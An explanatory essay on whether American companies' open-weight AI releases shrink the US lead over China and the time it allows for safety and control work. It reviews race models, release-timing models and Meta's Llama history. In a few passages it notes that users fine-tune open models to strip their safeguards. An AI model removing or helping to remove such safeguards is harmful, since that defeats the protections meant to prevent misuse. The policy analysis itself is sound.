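# Open-weight AI releases by American companies and the United States' lead in AI

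## Open weights, national leads and the case for using a lead to be careful

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama family is the best-known American example, and companies in France and China publish such models too. Some writers and companies want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI partly because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down to test its systems and fix their problems without falling behind. If an American company publishes the weights of a model close to the best in existence, foreign rivals get it the same day, and other American companies may lose the time they hoped to use for testing and fixes. Defenders of open weights reply that these releases spread American technology, and that Chinese developers have strong models anyway.

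### What a developer gives away

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on enormous amounts of text and other data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) that an AI model is just a large file of numbers on a server. Copying that file costs almost nothing, although producing it can be very expensive.

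The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers send requests to the company's servers through an app or a programming interface and receive only the output, so the company can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts and change the model overnight. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model, with Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen, which are open models that users can inspect, alter and run themselves. "Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source", since a company can publish a model's weights while keeping its training data and code secret, and many do.

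*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight models and their regulation, gives two basic reasons for concern: nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can get around the built-in safeguards. One way to do this is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data to change what it does. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, users have already posted thousands of variants with the safeguards deliberately removed, according to *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations. Those variants stay up even if the original developer takes down its download page. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can patch it for every customer at once, but if the model is open, the company can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

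### Counting a lead in months

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. If an American company reached a level in January and a Chinese company reached it in September, the American lead in January was eight months.

Nobody could have known that in January, so published estimates usually look backwards. Researchers take the rival's best model today and ask how long ago the leader had one as good. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) made this comparison for open-weight models and put them less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The backward figure matches the true lead only while the gap holds steady. It overstates the time the leader has left if the rival is speeding up, and understates it if the rival is running short of chips.

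Estimates of the lead also depend on whether they count unreleased models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so a comparison of generally available models would have missed it. The amount of progress made in a month can also vary. Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, and thinks a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones.

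### Using a model and building the next one

People in this debate often use "the lead" to mean two different things. A country can be ahead in the capabilities it can use today, such as finding software vulnerabilities, or in its ability to train the next, stronger model. Using a capability takes the weights and enough hardware to run them, while training a stronger model takes far more chips, along with researchers, data and methods that companies mostly keep to themselves.

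The two leads can differ greatly in size. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) puts the American lead in AI research and development at a few months and the lead in computing power, or "compute", at several years, with a ratio of about nine to one. Running many more experiments side by side does not make a laboratory learn proportionally faster, so Parrack roughly estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, also treats chips as the source of any lasting lead. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

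Publishing a model's weights gives its current capability to anyone with the machines to run it, but gives much less of the ability to build a successor. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe behind them would not do much for China, while the algorithmic secrets of the leading laboratories could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. Weights do give developers some help, because they reveal a model's architecture and provide a foreign company with a finished base for fine-tuning. They also make distillation easier, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A company that runs the stronger model on its own machines can collect as many outputs as it likes, and the model's developer can't cut off its access.

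A published or stolen model matters much more if it can itself do AI research. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China takes the weights of an automated researcher and sets it to work, and any American lead vanishes. If Parrack is right about compute, the lead probably wouldn't vanish, since a country with a ninth of the chips can run roughly a ninth as many copies. But it would still shrink, and the case is no longer remote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. As models do more of the research, a lead in usable capability increasingly becomes a lead in training too.

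### Why a lead might buy safety

Aschenbrenner made the argument most fully in another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, to follow quickly once AI systems can do research. Nobody has solved the technical problems of controlling such systems, so developers may need to stop for, say, six months at a critical moment, or to move much of their compute from capability to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A treaty could in principle give every country that time, but Aschenbrenner doubts that one would hold, because a country that cheated could pull permanently ahead within months. The remaining option is a lead long enough that the leader can "cash in" part of it, using the time for alignment.

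If a country two years ahead delays for six months, it is still eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. So the country with the shorter lead will not delay, and both sides race through the most dangerous period. In this argument, holding back means delaying a model, restricting it, or not building it at all. The margin for safety is the part of a lead that a country could use for testing, security or holding back without its rival overtaking it.

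A government may use only a small part of its lead to be careful. The people who want a lead for safety also want it for power. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological gap that let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a hundred hours of ground war in 1991. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), likens a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If months of lead are worth that much militarily, a government will be reluctant to give any of them up for testing. Aschenbrenner's answer is that once the leader's victory was certain, it would offer its rivals non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for rules against proliferation.

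Anthropic's paper of May 2026 made a similar argument about current policy. The company estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and it describes two versions of 2028. In the favourable one, the United States has tightened its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and when an American company makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, China trails by only a few months, companies on both sides feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

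In the favourable scenario, though, the lead is still growing, so nobody is using it to slow down. Anthropic says the "breathing room" would let democracies set rules and norms for AI. Safety benefits mainly from lower competitive pressure. Amodei went further in September and proposed deliberately slowing, or "pacing", the frontier. He said an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. He also set a limit. As Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, restates it in *The Race to What?* (2026), developers in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

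### What the lead consists of

Bauschard complains that this reasoning is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. One country may have the best model for mathematics while another has put more AI into its factories, and a model released in September can lose first place in October. Bauschard looks for a concrete difference in what one side can do to the other, such as a cyberattack that the defender can neither detect nor recover from, and a leaderboard position does not establish such a difference.

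Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related case against Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic expects armed forces to field a new AI capability in weeks. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly; electricity took decades to transform militaries. He is also not convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes, and he points to a formal race model in which extra competitors sometimes reduce the danger. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would decide a war. It is a weaker answer to the worry about AI research, since a laboratory can use its own new model immediately, though Ding notes that even OpenAI's engineers had to reorganise their work around AI agents and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the agents'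 work.

A long lead could even be dangerous. Bauschard warns that China might respond to an overwhelming American advantage by acting while it still could. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, as he expects tremendous incentives for a first strike, at least initially.

With open weights, it is especially important to specify what a lead is in, because publishing them may weaken a country's position in one respect and strengthen it in another. Anthropic lists four fronts of competition: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience. In its unfavourable scenario, China wins foreign markets with cheap models that customers can run in their own data centres, as open weights allow. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026 whose signatories include Meta, Microsoft and IBM, claims that open-weight AI can extend American technological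 leadership. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, disputes that openness is a cheap way for adversaries to advance. Both sides could be right, each about a different front. However, the safety argument depends on the gap in capability, and a larger market share does not by itself give anyone more time to test a model.

### The claim in five premises

Aschenbrenner mainly fears theft. Anthropic is mainly worried about smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation through fraudulent accounts, and it mentions open weights only as something that Chinese laboratories publish. Parrack states the general point behind these fears, which is that a lead is "functionally illusory" if a rival can copy most of it overnight. An American company that publishes its weights makes the copying legal and free. But such a release undermines American caution only if five things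 are true.

1. The lead is large enough to use. Repeated measurements of American and Chinese models bear on this, and so do estimates of how long the safety work takes. Aschenbrenner's example is six months and Amodei speaks of a year or two, so a lead of "several months" might cover the first and would not cover the second.

2. A domestic firm publishes near-frontier weights. Company release records can settle this. The quantity to look for is the release lag, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and someone publishing open weights of equal capability. A model that arrives after rivals have caught up by themselves gives away no lead, however popular it is.

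3. Rivals can use the weights. Documented cases of foreign developers building on American models are the direct evidence, and technical tests can show how much a developer gains from having the weights. Running a model is a lower bar than training a better one with its help, and a case that clears the lower bar does not prove the higher.

4. The lead shrinks as a result. This is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so it depends on the rival's substitutes: its own development, theft, distillation or a different open model. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs twelve months to match a new American model unaided, and an American company publishes an equal model after four. The release saves the laboratory eight months. If it could have distilled a similar model in five months, the release saves it one. Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*, a newsletter essay, rests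 on this point: the American lead is real, but Chinese developers have good models of their own and do not need to copy. Policy analysts ask the same thing about misuse when they speak of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what available models and tools already make possible.

5. Other firms' restraint then achieves less. If one company delays a model for six months of testing while a competitor publishes an equal one, the capability is out regardless, and the careful company has lost customers as well. The evidence here is what companies do after a rival's release, and what they have written into their safety frameworks, the published rules by which they test models and decide when to restrict or stop them. Restraint keeps some of its value even so. A company that holds back a model stronger than anything published still keeps that extra capability out of circulation, and a company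 that tests its own systems carefully still lowers the chance that those systems cause an accident.

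## What theoretical models say about releasing weights during a race

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not from a published model, shows when a release can shorten a lead. Suppose a rival working on its own would need D months to match the leader's current capability. A domestic company releases the weights of an equally capable model r months after that capability first appears, and the rival needs another a months to get the model running. The rival takes the quicker route, so the lead in usable capability is min(D, r + a), the smaller of the two numbers.

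If D = 12, r = 2.5 and a = 1, the release cuts the lead from 12 months to 3.5, and a country that could have spent six months on control work no longer can. If D = 3, r = 6 and a = 1, the lead is 3 months with or without the release, because the rival catches up by itself in month 3 and could not use the published weights until month 7. People who argue against open weights are assuming something like the first case, and those who reply that rivals have good models anyway are assuming the second.

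When several companies release weights, the earliest release determines r. Suppose one American company publishes a model after 2.5 months and another publishes an equal model after 3. If only the first had held back, the lead would have been 4 months instead of 3.5, and if only the second had held back, the lead would not have changed. Each company could truthfully say that its own release made almost no difference, even though the two releases together shortened the lead by 8.5 months.

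Nobody knows D in advance. If the rival has the same chance of success every month and needs 12 months on average, a release that becomes usable after 3.5 months leaves an expected lead of about 3.0 months. In the second case, the expected lead still falls, from 3 months to about 2.7, because the rival will sometimes take longer than average and published weights limit that delay.

All of this concerns usable capability. For the lead in training the next model, the adoption time a would be longer.

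### Openness and the option of pausing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected openness to pausing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), years before the debate over Llama. By openness he mainly means publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He argues that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mostly in computing power and data. More developers would then be close to the frontier, and the last stage of the race to superintelligence would be tighter.

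In a tight race, the leader might be unable to pause without losing its lead. Bostrom thinks this matters most if developers can't build some necessary part of the control mechanism until the rest of the system is highly developed. In his example, designing and testing that part takes six months after the AI is otherwise fully functional. A team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. The more teams are near the frontier, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree on a delay.

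Making a system safer can also make it slower. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which a developer could use only if it were far ahead of its rivals. The type of lead matters here, because publishing algorithms or weights would not remove an advantage in compute. The American advantage in compute, which Parrack estimates at about nine to one, might cover a safety method that made systems a few times slower, but not a hundred times slower. By Bostrom's reasoning, publishing would also make compute more important, so the United States might keep some margin for safety even if AI development were very open.

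He acknowledges that openness has several benefits. It spreads useful technology cheaply and makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI. It also lets outside researchers examine the systems, which may help safety more than capability, because developers already get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe. A developer that credibly commits to sharing also gives its competitors less reason to hurry, since they would benefit even if they lost the race.

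Bostrom doubts that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, as some people hope. One reason is that openness encourages developers to build on the same code, so their systems may share the same flaw. This applies directly to open weights, since developers can build thousands of variants from one trained model.

His conclusions are tentative and depend on timing. If advanced AI is far off, whatever a developer publishes now would have spread anyway by the time it matters, so early openness has little downside. A developer could start open and close later, but a promise to share is not credible if the developer can reverse it. This defence of early openness has weakened since 2017 because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. The argument about pausing is weaker for weights than for full openness, because weights do not include the training methods.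 The benefit to outside safety researchers is almost as large, since weights let them study a model directly.

### How the size of a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same worry as a simple game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

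Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The version of the game in which every team knows the others' capabilities most closely matches the argument about national leads. If the top two teams' capabilities differ by Δ and the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to cut its safety that far as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.6 runs a 40% risk of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.2,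 the risk rises to 80%.

The game has no move for publishing weights, but publishing them would plausibly change its inputs. It would shrink Δ if it helped the runner-up more than the leader. It could also bring in new teams, and it would show everyone how capable the publisher is. When μ = 1, the whole spread in capability is no larger than what a team can gain by dropping all precautions, and the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

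| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages depend entirely on the assumptions, so the direction of each effect is more useful than its size. Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column, although extra teams can reduce it when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. The game is also safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which surprised the three researchers.

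Enmity matters as much as the lead, because the leader's safety is Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. A release that halved the lead would therefore not reduce safety if it also halved the enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies among the ways to build trust. That might work between friendly laboratories, but publicly releasing American weights seems much less likely to halve the hostility between Washington and Beijing.

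Newer models include agreements to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms share the risk of a disaster, and each sees the other's internal progress only after a deployment lag. A longer lag makes cheating on a slowdown more attractive, because the firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A company that publishes its best model immediately has no such hidden lead. Visibility is helpful in the 2026 model but dangerous in the 2013 game, probably because the teams in the older game have no agreement to protect.

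*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. If open weights let more companies compete near the frontier, the industry might spend less on safety even if no single company behaved recklessly.

There is also a little behavioural evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe AI development. In exploratory analyses, their choices depended on their position and on how the game had gone, and unsafe development was attractive when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices once the analysis accounted for these two factors.

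This result complicates the case against publishing weights. A release that helps a struggling competitor might make that competitor more careful and the leader less careful. The experiment did not test open weights, and laboratories and governments may not behave like participants in a game. Still, a larger American lead could make American companies more careful while pushing Chinese companies to take more risks.

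### Open models and the incentive to train bigger ones

Free models could also slow a race by making it less profitable. The forum post *how do open ai models affect incentive to race* works through a simple case in which a closed company earns money only from the difference in quality between its model and the best open one. The company has a model of quality y and is considering an upgrade to quality z, and everyone knows when a better open model will arrive.

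If the new open model is still worse than the company's old closed model, upgrading the closed model brings in the same extra revenue as before. If the open model is better than the old closed model, the old one will earn nothing once the open model is released, and the upgrade will earn only the difference in value between it and the open model. For example, suppose the old closed model is worth 3 per day to each customer and the upgrade is worth 6. Upgrading adds 3 per customer per day if the open model is worth 2, but only 1 if the open model is worth 5. So a better open model either reduces the incentive to train a bigger closed model or leaves that incentive unchanged.

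The reasoning is sound and weighs against Bostrom's argument, but it covers only revenue from customers who can switch freely. A company that expects enormous value from reaching superintelligence first, or a government that wants military superiority, does not stop because subscriptions have become less profitable. A company might also decide that it can keep charging for its models only by getting further ahead of the free ones. The post leaves out this possibility because it compares only one upgrade with no upgrade.

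### Which company publishes first

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when a developer in a winner-takes-all race would choose to open its model. Each developer starts from a position set by its internal progress. If it opens its model, it gains from the wider community's bug fixes and improvements, and from a reputation that helps it recruit. Each competitor also gains, because it can learn from the model and build on it. The developer wants to maximise its own position minus that of its best competitor, so it opens if its own gain is larger than the resulting rise in the best competitor's position.

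An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a national lead. An American company leads with a position of 10, a Chinese laboratory is at 8, and a second American company is at 6. If the second company opens its model, it rises to 7, the leader rises to 10.2, and the Chinese laboratory rises to 9.5. The second company opens its model because doing so cuts its distance from the leader from 4 to 3.2, but the leader's margin over the Chinese laboratory also falls, from 2 to 0.7. That smaller margin doesn't affect the second company's decision, because in the theoretical model it compares itself only with the leader.

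The leader, by contrast, would stay closed if opening raised its own position by 1 and the Chinese laboratory's by 2.5, because its margin would shrink from 2 to 0.5. Mladenovic and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that a developer far enough behind can gain more from openness than it loses by strengthening those ahead. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of the same decision, also predicts that a larger quality lead over open alternatives favours staying closed, and that a company with a wide lead may even want the open ecosystem to work less well.

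The game represents partial opening, such as releasing weights, as a number between 0 and 1. If developers can open partially, at least one stable outcome always exists, meaning one in which no developer wants to change its choice. If they must open fully or not at all, everyone staying closed is stable, but it is computationally hard to determine whether any other stable outcome exists. The game assumes that developers know exactly how much everyone would gain. It also leaves out accidents and misuse, and it measures social welfare by total scientific progress, so a capability that reaches a rival counts as a benefit. The game is therefore more useful for explaining which developers publish than for judging whether they should.

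Companies may also publish because they misjudge the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of whether the action is a good idea are imperfect. If the action is harmful, the member with the most optimistic estimate is the one who takes it. If each of N members has a probability p of wrongly approving the action, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

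Suppose six companies could each publish a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the release as safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. With ten companies it is 65%. One release is enough, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it.

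The 47% figure depends on companies making mistakes independently. AI companies read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, and if they all made the same judgement, the figure would be 10%. But the calculation also leaves out self-interest. A company that expects to profit from a release has a further reason to conclude that the release is safe.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, raise the standard an action must meet, or defer to a majority vote. If all six companies followed a majority vote and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 47% to about 0.1%. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they agreed on safety guidelines.

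National rules would solve only part of the problem. The paper warns that if people defer to the laws of their own country, the curse can reappear between countries, because the most permissive country determines the outcome. If three of the six companies were foreign and the three American ones always held back, the chance of at least one mistaken release would still be 27%. That is much lower than 47%, but the remaining risk gives an American company reason to doubt how much its own restraint achieves.

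"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" raises an important objection to its own principle. Progress has often come from people who defied their contemporaries, and someone who followed an imagined vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably not have leaked them. A rule that stops harmful releases would stop some good ones too. The curse is a reason for caution about a release that may well be harmful, but it does not help to decide whether a particular release is harmful.

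### Whether rivals would get the capability anyway

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the fullest formal treatment of the claim that withholding a model is pointless because rivals have other ways to get one. It considers a laboratory that has already built a model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep access under its control, give selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with minimal restrictions. Commey ranks these four policies by their effect on society as a whole.

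Three groups use the resulting capability. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminal groups, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easily available. Defenders include the many organisations and software maintainers who protect their own systems but often lack the money or expertise to find a substitute.

If the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that these waits are exponentially distributed, so a group's chance of getting a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. A group with a yearly rate λ waits 1/λ years on average. The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

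Rates from separate routes add up. If theft contributed 0.30, distillation 0.40 and foreign open models 0.25, the total would be 0.95. Stopping all distillation would then reduce the total to 0.55 and lengthen the average wait to 1.8 years. Controls on one route can therefore be useful even when others remain open.

The central result, "access inversion", is that withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster, that is, when their λ is higher. Withholding delays both groups, but in this case it delays defenders more. Access is measured in discounted time, which counts earlier years more heavily. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, adversaries would have access for about 2.09 discounted years and defenders for about 1.90.

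After one year without a release, sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of having found a substitute (1 − e^−0.95), and defenders have a 50% chance (1 − e^−0.70). An immediate release raises both to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. If both groups find the model equally useful, the release has added more expected capability to the defenders.

This alone does not favour release. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no substitutes, so a release could add close to the full 100 points for them. The comparison also reverses if defenders substitute faster than adversaries. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders. Even adversaries who substitute faster can gain more from a release than defenders do if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

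Commey then asks how fast adversaries must find substitutes before publishing is better than controlled access. In a simplified version of the model that assumes harm is proportional to capability, the advantage of publishing always rises with the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. If controlled access is better when adversaries could never find a substitute, and publishing is better when they could find one instantly, there is a single threshold rate, ρθ/(1 − θ), above which publishing is better. Here ρ is the discount rate, and θ is the net loss from publishing when adversaries have no other route to the capability, as a share of the total harm they could do with it.

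At a discount rate of 0.35, θ = 0.6 gives a threshold of 0.525 a year, which means publishing is better if adversaries would need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, that cutoff falls to about four months. Small disagreements about misuse or the benefits of open models can therefore reverse the answer. There may also be no threshold. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries catch up, and if the benefits of openness are large enough, publishing is better even when they are slow.

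Giving defenders a head start is an alternative to both. It provides exclusive protection only if defenders deploy the model before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's baseline, where selected defenders take about five months on average to deploy, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries found a substitute in three months on average, it would succeed only 11% of the time. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) also model the timing of release in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They find that early access for defenders creates a protective gap, while giving both sides the same model can leave defenders doing more work only to maintain their position. A laboratory has to weigh that gap against the drawbacks of delay.

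The case closest to the dispute over China is one in which a rival state already has an adequate substitute for the American model. Withholding the model does not remove that state's capability, but it may deprive American defenders of a useful tool. Even then, publishing with safeguards is better only if the gains from defence and other uses, minus the added opportunistic misuse, exceed the yearly equivalent of the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. With Commey's illustrative values, the other benefits exceed the extra misuse by about 0.05 units of welfare a year, while the loss from irreversibility is about 0.13. Better defence would therefore have to contribute more than roughly 0.08 units a year to justify publishing.

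It is also easy to underestimate D, the time a rival would need alone, because any estimate comes from a world in which the rival has already learned from weights, papers and code published by American companies. Without them, D might be longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leading and a following country, finds that a lead gives time to respond because the follower must first erase it, and that a follower that relies little on diffusion erases it faster. Past releases may therefore have helped create the fast followers whose speed is now an argument for further releases.

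### How much Commey's results depend on the chosen numbers

Commey also runs a more detailed version of the model in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. In the baseline, giving defenders a head start of about 1.7 years does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access ranks third, and releasing minimally restricted weights ranks last. The best head start is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating 1.7 years as a recommendation.

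To test other assumptions, Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations Commey chose to examine, not the probability that each policy is right.

The results depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of cases with a narrower set of ranges and in 32.3% with a wider set, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Assumptions about misuse affect the results more than assumptions about the speed of substitution by sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and in 38.2% in the highest. Its share falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary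 substitution to 12.9% in the fastest.

None of these inputs comes from measurements of actual adversaries or defenders. Published estimates of how far open models trail the frontier don't provide them either, because the date a comparable model appears differs from the date a particular group can use it. Commey lists the time sophisticated actors need to obtain an adequate substitute among the quantities nobody has measured.

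A more basic limitation for the argument about leads is that Commey's model describes misuse and defence after a laboratory has finished an AI system, and leaves out the race to train the next one. In the model, benefits to hospitals and software maintainers can outweigh the capability that a release gives to a hostile state. But if that state is also racing to build superintelligence, better tools for hospitals do not give an American laboratory more time to test its next system.

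## The record of American companies' release decisions, 2023 to 2026

American companies have published the weights of many language models since 2023, but none was the strongest in the world when it came out. Meta came closest, in July 2024. Since then, the companies with the best American models have kept them closed, and any weights they published were for smaller, older or weaker models.

A company's best model can be far from the frontier. In 2023 Meta published its best language model, but OpenAI already had a much better one. In October 2026 Meta deliberately published a model weaker than its best, but by then it had nearly caught up with its rivals, so this release was probably closer to the frontier than the 2023 one.

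### Meta's Llama models

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023, in four sizes with up to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, making them available to anyone. Meta had hoped to let outsiders study the weights without making them public, but that is hard to maintain once many people outside the company have copies.

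In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and let most companies use the model commercially for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission, and the licence forbade anyone to use Llama's outputs to improve other language models. The largest version had 70 billion parameters. Zuckerberg later conceded that Llama 2 was only comparable to an older generation of models.

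Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published on 23 July 2024, was much stronger. It was Meta's best model, and it scored about as well on many standard tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading closed model of the time. Meta also dropped its ban on using outputs to improve other models, provided that the new models' names began with "Llama", which in effect permitted distillation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, expected distillation and fine-tuning to be the release's main practical effect. He saw no reason to think that Meta's remaining conditions would stop people, especially overseas and in China, from doing what they wanted with the model. Meta can enforce a licence far more easily against an American competitor than against a Chinese laboratory, so licence terms do little to protect a national lead.

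With the model, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), in which he answered people who wanted to close American models to keep them from China. He thought this would fail because foreign adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are not nearly secure enough to prevent theft. He argued that only a few large companies and America's adversaries would then have the leading models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would not, and that the United States would be less likely to lead at all. He preferred an open ecosystem in which leading American companies worked closely with the government and its allies so that they could use new advances first.

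In terms of the formula min(D, r + a), Zuckerberg was arguing that theft already makes D very small, so publishing gives up almost nothing. A month earlier, Aschenbrenner had concluded from the same poor security that laboratories should lock down their weights. Zuckerberg's argument holds only if theft is both likely and fast. A thief may fail, take a year, or get an old model, whereas anyone can download published weights. A company also can't take back weights it has published, while it can still improve poor security.

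Meta stressed its nationality more over time. In November 2024 it offered Llama for American national security work. Fortune (2024) reported that the defence contractor Scale AI was fine-tuning the model for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, wrote that "as an American company" Meta wanted to support the security and prosperity of the United States and its closest allies.

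The 2024 letter also forecast that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, but they did not. Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a much larger third, Behemoth, which it never published. Developers were disappointed, and some felt misled because Meta had entered a specially tuned version in the chatbot ranking LMArena. That version came second, while the downloadable version ranked far lower.

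### Meta's closed models and its partial return to open weights

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a post about "personal superintelligence" that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases. Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to publish a model.

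Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama, which had met with a "middling reaction", and says Zuckerberg promised new open models in the same family. Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best model before the company had caught up with its rivals. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark led on some tests of health questions and of combining text with images, but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out tasks over many steps.

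The company returned to open weights four months later, and for the rest of the year it released both kinds.

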